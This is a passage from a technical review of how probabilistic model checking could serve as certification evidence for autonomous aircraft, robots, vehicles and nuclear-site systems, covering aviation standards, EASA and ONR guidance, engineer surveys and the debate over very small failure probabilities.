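None of these works describes a proof certificate for a deployed autonomous system. Chatterjee and colleagues used benchmark models, as did Kohlen and colleagues. The aircraft, robot and vehicle studies described earlier took their figures from PRISM, Storm or purpose-built programs and presented no certificates that others could check. A company may have used certificates without saying so publicly, but no public example shows how an assessor would handle one.

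A certificate would not have addressed the largest source of error in most of those studies. It could have confirmed the handover robot's first calculated success rate of 99.9995 per cent, because the mistake was in how the model represented the sensors. A certificate for the radiation-inspection model would also have treated the faulty commands as part of the system.

The checker also takes the property as given. If the engineer asks for the probability of a collision within ten steps when a mission lasts a hundred, a valid certificate proves that the ten-step probability is correct, but not how likely a collision is over the whole mission.

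Storm also has to turn the engineer's file into the list of states that the checker receives, and Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified this step. If Storm translated a command incorrectly, the certificate would be valid for a model the engineer didn't intend. Running the same file through PRISM would be an easy extra test, since two separately written programs are less likely to make the same mistake.

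The certificate does not cover the code on the robot. For example, the certified policy may be to drive slowly near people, but a programmer could enter the wrong speed, or the motor controller could fail to carry out the command. Finding such faults requires testing the software or proving it correct.

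## What have regulators and engineers made of this evidence?

There appears to be no public record of an authority approving an autonomous system based on probabilistic model checking. ACAS X came closest, but the main published evidence for its approval in Europe was simulation. Neither EASA nor the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has announced such an approval, and none of the drone, robot, car and ship studies reports one. Such approvals may still exist, since manufacturers rarely publish what they submit to an authority.

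The underlying mathematics is much less controversial. Aircraft makers have used Markov chains to calculate the probability of hardware failures since at least the 1990s, and authorities accept the results. But there is no precedent for approving an autonomous system based on the probability that it will make a bad decision.

### Where probabilities already count in aviation

Aviation rules limit how often a failure may occur, and the limit depends on how serious the consequences are. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, give these limits:

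| Consequence of the failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Equivalent for one aircraft in constant flight |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | Once in 42 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Once in 11 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Once in 1,100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Once in 114,000 years |

Engineers usually show that an aircraft design meets its safety limits by following ARP4761, a guideline that describes Markov analysis alongside fault trees. Suppose an aircraft has a main controller and a backup, each of which fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and losing both would be catastrophic. If the crew checks both before every one-hour flight, the chance of losing both in that hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if a failed backup stays hidden until an inspection every 1,000 hours, the backup has already failed on about 0.5 per cent of flights. The rate of losing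 both is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit. A Markov chain can capture this difference by including a state in which the backup has failed and nobody knows. PRISM or Storm could do the same calculation, and the study of BMW's vehicle guidance designs used this kind of analysis.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, and engineers choose one according to how much harm a failure could do. Level A requires the most rigorous development and testing. RTCA, which publishes the standard, warns in it that reaching a level does not give the software a failure rate, so engineers cannot treat the software in a safety assessment as they would a pump or a sensor.

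A supplement called DO-333, published in 2011, allows formal methods to replace some of the usual reviews and tests. It covers theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which approximates all of a program's possible behaviours. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Applicants must also describe and justify every assumption, and some tests on the real hardware are still required. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380's software, so authorities have approved aircraft with formal evidence, though not probabilistic evidence.

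Probabilistic model checking could meet the first two conditions with some care. Default value iteration would fail the soundness condition, but interval iteration with directed rounding would meet it. The condition about assumptions is harder to meet, since every probability in the model is an assumption the applicant would have to justify.

DO-333 also has a narrower scope than most of the studies, because it concerns whether software meets its requirements. A collision probability depends on weather, sensors and other traffic as well as software, so it belongs in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. But Patchett and colleagues point out that the usual assessment covers little of the decision-making that software takes over from a pilot. Authorities handle that through separate licensing and have never needed a failure rate for pilots' judgment. The 0.91 per cent chance that TaxiNet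 steers an aircraft off the taxiway within three steps therefore has no obvious place in the existing rules, even if the figure is right.

Patchett and colleagues also describe an impasse. Designers want clear rules before they build an unmanned aircraft, while regulators want to examine an existing aircraft before they write the rules.

### Qualifying the model checker

If engineers rely on a tool's output without checking it, the tool needs qualification. DO-330, the aviation standard for this, has five levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The level depends on the software the tool is used for and on what a fault in the tool could do.

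A model checker used only to verify a design can miss an error but cannot introduce one into the aircraft. For the most critical software, it would need to be qualified at tool qualification level 5 (TQL-5), or at TQL-4 if the applicant also uses its results to justify omitting other checks. At TQL-5, users mainly have to specify what they need from the tool and show that it meets those needs in their own setting.

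A model checker that synthesises a policy would need stricter qualification, because a bug could put a wrong action into the table that the aircraft carries. For the most critical software, it would need TQL-1, which has requirements close to those for the flight software itself. University teams that release new versions of their tools every year would find these requirements very hard to meet. An applicant could avoid TQL-1 by checking the finished policy with a separate tool, which would need only one of the lower levels.

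Proof certificates would also avoid the need to qualify the whole model checker, since the small checking program would need qualification instead. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. The same reasoning would help with PRISM and Storm, neither of which appears to have a published DO-330 qualification. Engineers who generate the model from a diagram, as with RoboChart, would also have to qualify the translator or check its output.

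### EASA's guidance on artificial intelligence

EASA has not finished its rules for AI. In November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was still working towards those requirements.

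In the meantime, EASA publishes concept papers that show applicants what it expects. EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. The second issue, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists or cooperates with people.

Formal methods have two main roles in that issue. EASA considers them promising for testing whether a network still works in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog, but notes that current methods are limited to local evaluations. A local evaluation might prove that small changes to one image cannot alter the network's answer, but that proof would not cover images that look quite different. EASA also expects that applicants will need formal methods to show that a trained network keeps its properties when it is converted to run on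 the aircraft's computer.

Neither role involves calculating the probability of an accident, but EASA does require applicants to give a probabilistic bound on how much worse a network could perform in operation than during development. One formula in the concept paper uses the network's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity. If the VC dimension is 100,000 and the developers have 10 million training images, the formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rates in development and operation differ by less than 23 percentage points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead. For a set the size of TaxiNet's 11,108 images, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound gives a margin of about 1.3 percentage points.

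The aircraft's safety assessment then has to use the measured performance, and this step is probably the best opportunity to apply probabilistic model checking. EASA does not suggest the method here, but a Markov chain can turn an error rate per image into the probability of leaving the taxiway, which is closer to what a safety assessor needs.

Test data that meets EASA's criteria would not be enough for a model like TaxiNet's. EASA asks for images sampled independently across the network's operating conditions, but such a model also needs recordings of whole journeys.

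EASA does not yet accept systems that continue to learn in operation. It is unclear how this would affect a vehicle that updates the probabilities in its own safety model, as in the valve and wind farm missions. The vehicle's controller would not be learning, but its decisions could still change as new data came in.

EASA has also studied formal methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes their trial on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff. The team used formal methods and statistics to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They concluded that the tools need further development to handle larger networks.

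The studies of drones and taxiing aircraft are closer to the third concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in draft in June for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during operation. Symbolic AI probably includes the "rational agent" that Webster and colleagues checked against the Rules of the Air.

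International standards bodies have gone slightly further in naming techniques. ISO/IEC (2023) lists model checking as a way to assess the robustness of neural networks that maintain a state. A draft ISO/IEC standard on verifying AI systems covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Both documents give guidance on how to do this work but do not require authorities to accept the results.

### Nuclear sites

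ONR mostly sets goals and leaves the operator of each nuclear site to choose its methods and defend them in a safety case. In principle, an operator could submit a result from PRISM without waiting for ONR to approve the technique in general. In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, ONR asks for evidence that the developers of computer-based safety systems worked to a high standard, and for independent checks on the finished product. A probabilistic model built by a separate team might count towards the independent checks.

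ONR staff also co-wrote *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper, with staff from the University of Manchester and Maynooth University. It has sections on formal methods and verification tools, followed by principles for design, verification, operation and maintenance. *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, 2022) describes the white paper as a basis for further consultation and discussion. The white paper shows that ONR staff take formal methods seriously, but it does not commit ONR to accepting a particular result.

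In its other publications, ONR is cautious about how much anyone can prove. A research report it published in 2021 found that methods for validating machine learning were still under development. ONR then ran "sandbox" projects, in which regulators and companies work through possible uses of AI together before anyone applies for permission. *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends introducing AI in phases and analysing the hazards of each way of using it. It also recommends that developers assume their training data are no longer adequate when a system moves to a new operation.

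That last recommendation would affect probabilistic models too. If a robot's camera missed 1 per cent of obstacles in one building, an operator could not simply use the same figure for a building with different lighting.

A later project brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations, including Sellafield and Rolls-Royce Submarines, to discuss four industrial examples. ONR (2026) announced the findings in May. The disclaimer in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence* states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position.

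ONR has also published the safety consultancy Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which proposes introducing AI step by step, beginning with systems that pose minimal safety risk. It models risk by how autonomous a system is and how serious its failures could be. It also considers whether staff would notice a failure and could recover from it, which an operator could represent in a Markov model as the chance of detecting the failure and the time needed to correct it. The first nuclear uses of probabilistic model checking might therefore be for low-risk systems, where operators could compare the calculated figures with experience.

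### Road vehicles and machinery

The rules for automated vehicles and machines require a mixture of analysis, tests and documents. None of them prescribes or excludes probabilistic model checking.

| Rules | Timetable | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving systems | A UNECE working party completed the draft in January 2026, for a vote planned in June | A safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in use |
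| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | Similar evidence, with proof that any simulation tools are credible |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government plan to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | A risk assessment and technical documents, plus independent assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning |

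The EU's vehicle rules offer the clearest use for a calculated probability, because they give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To support that figure at 95 per cent confidence by driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. Ten thousand cars driving eight hours a day would take just over a year to cover those hours, but the manufacturer needs approval before it can put that many on the road, so it has to rely partly on models. An assessor would presumably want the manufacturer to show that a Markov model is credible in the same way as a simulator, by comparing its predictions with real drives.

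The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but gives no numerical limit. A calculated crash probability would be useful only if it could be compared with a figure for such drivers on the same roads. Ordinary accident statistics do not provide that figure, because they include drunk, tired and reckless drivers.

The UN rules extend the approach of the earlier regulation on lane-keeping systems to automated driving in general. The safety case could include a calculated probability as evidence, such as an estimate of how often a car would meet heavy rain, a stopped lorry and a late detection together. The tests and the reports from vehicles in use could then show whether the estimate was reasonable.

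Car makers also have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system is working but its abilities are insufficient for the situation, such as when a camera fails to recognise a cyclist in low sun. It requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk and provide evidence that they meet them. A model of perception errors fits this standard much better than ISO 26262, which deals with faults.

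Machinery makers already calculate failure probabilities. ISO 13849-1 sets "performance levels" for safety functions, such as stopping a robot when a door opens. Level d allows a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. Few engineers do the mathematics themselves, because the standard provides tables calculated with Markov models.

These levels cover failures in the control system, but not the chance that an operator walks into the welding cell at a dangerous moment, which belongs in the risk assessment. Engineers usually rate such events with words or scores, so a probabilistic model could add detail if the employer has records of what operators do. Under the new Machinery Regulation, an independent body will have to assess safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The maker of a machine with such functions would have to persuade that body, as well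 as its own engineers, that the probabilistic model is realistic.

### What surveys of engineers found

Engineers who have used formal methods tend to report good results. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) presents data on 62 industrial projects. In 92 per cent of them, respondents thought formal methods had improved quality. Respondents reported lower costs in 37 per cent of projects and higher costs in 7 per cent. They reported that the work took less time in 35 per cent and more time in 12 per cent. The rest reported no effect or had no data. People whose projects went badly may have been less willing to take part, so these figures probably overstate the benefits.

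Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 professionals from Europe and North America. Many intended to use formal methods more, which suggests they found them useful, but they did not find them easy to use. Scaling, skills and education were among the main obstacles. Gleirscher also knows these obstacles from working on the controller for the welding cell.

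In a third survey, *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) asked 130 leading experts what holds back wider use of formal methods in industry. About seven in ten cited engineers' lack of training, about two thirds cited academic tools' limitations and lack of professional maintenance, and nearly two thirds cited the steep learning curve.

These surveys covered formal methods in general. Probabilistic model checking may be harder to adopt than most, because its users need statistics to estimate the probabilities as well as the same skills in logic and modelling. But safety engineers already know fault trees and failure rates, so they may find a probability easier to use than a mathematical proof.

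Researchers who use the method can answer some of the complaints. RoboChart and sentence templates reduce the training engineers need. Reductions like the one Storm achieved for BMW's largest fault tree can help with scaling, although adding a little detail to a model can quickly cancel such gains, as in the drone models. Better tool maintenance depends more on money than on research, and companies may hesitate to pay for tools that no authority asks them to use.

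Doubts about the model are harder to answer. Fisher and colleagues expect every model to be wrong somewhere, so they would combine formal verification with systematic tests and monitoring during operation. Patchett and colleagues think an unmanned aircraft is unlikely ever to be certified on virtual evidence alone, including simulation. They still consider the work worthwhile because it helps a test team identify the most uncertain or dangerous conditions and avoid using flights on easy ones.

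This modest defence fits the handover study, where the model was most useful when it disagreed with the other methods. Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, advises engineers in its guide *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* that if they find no negative evidence, they should suspect they have not looked hard enough. That advice applies well to a calculated probability of exactly 0 or 1.

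### The dispute over very small probabilities

The most serious disagreement is over aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion test hours without a catastrophic failure to support that limit at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to complete them.

Two papers from 1993 argued against claims of this kind for software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if engineers know almost nothing else about a system, a thousand hours without a failure give it only about an even chance of surviving the next thousand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs,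 because they would have to show that the programs fail independently.

A probabilistic model appears to avoid the long wait by multiplying the probabilities of more common events. Suppose a camera fails to detect another aircraft at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the radar also misses that aircraft with probability 10⁻⁵. The product is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit. Engineers could measure the camera's rate in about 30,000 hours and test the radar on about 300,000 other encounters.

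But the radar's figure of one miss in 100,000 has to hold when the camera has failed. If heavy rain affects both, the radar might miss one in a thousand of those cases, and the true rate would then be 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. To rule this out directly, engineers would have to observe about 300,000 camera failures. At 10⁻⁴ per hour, these would take three billion hours to occur, so testing the model's assumption of independence directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

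Users of such models can reasonably reply that engineers could cause the first failure on purpose, for example by covering the camera or flying in heavy rain, and see how the radar performs. This can save a lot of time compared with waiting for natural failures, but the deliberate failures have to resemble the natural ones. If the engineers don't know that low sun affects both sensors, they won't include it in the tests.

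Another reply is that authorities already accept figures of 10⁻⁹ for hardware, although nobody has tested those directly either. Makers of aircraft systems support these figures with measured failure rates for parts and a separate search for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or a fire in one compartment. But many hardware failures come from wear, which varies between parts, whereas copies of a program contain the same mistakes. An autonomous system's errors also depend on its surroundings, so its parts are more likely to fail together.

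ONR deals with the issue by limiting what operators can claim. Under its principles, operators should generally not claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands for backup systems that could all fail from a common cause, even if their calculation gives a smaller number. The rule is blunt and may undervalue an unusually good design, but it prevents anyone from reaching 10⁻⁹ merely by multiplying enough small numbers together.

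*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a partial way round the assumption of independence. It describes a complex system with a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it free of faults. If the main system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Multiplying the two figures is valid because whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on what the main system does on that demand. The second figure is hard to justify because it expresses confidence in a proof and cannot come from counting failures.

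The conservative Bayesian method that Zhao and colleagues used for underwater vehicles has a similar difficulty. If engineers are 90 per cent confident that a catastrophic failure is impossible, about 41 million failure-free hours bring the expected rate down to 10⁻⁹. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could fly those hours in under five years. The reduction in required hours is large, but almost all of it comes from the engineers' initial 90 per cent confidence. Patchett and colleagues also question whether a failure probability stays the same over time, since some faults may appear only after years of successful operation.

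The dispute matters much less for claims that engineers can test, such as the warehouse robot's limit of one collision in 1,000 missions. The robot's maker could calculate the probability of a collision and then test whether the robot does as well as predicted.
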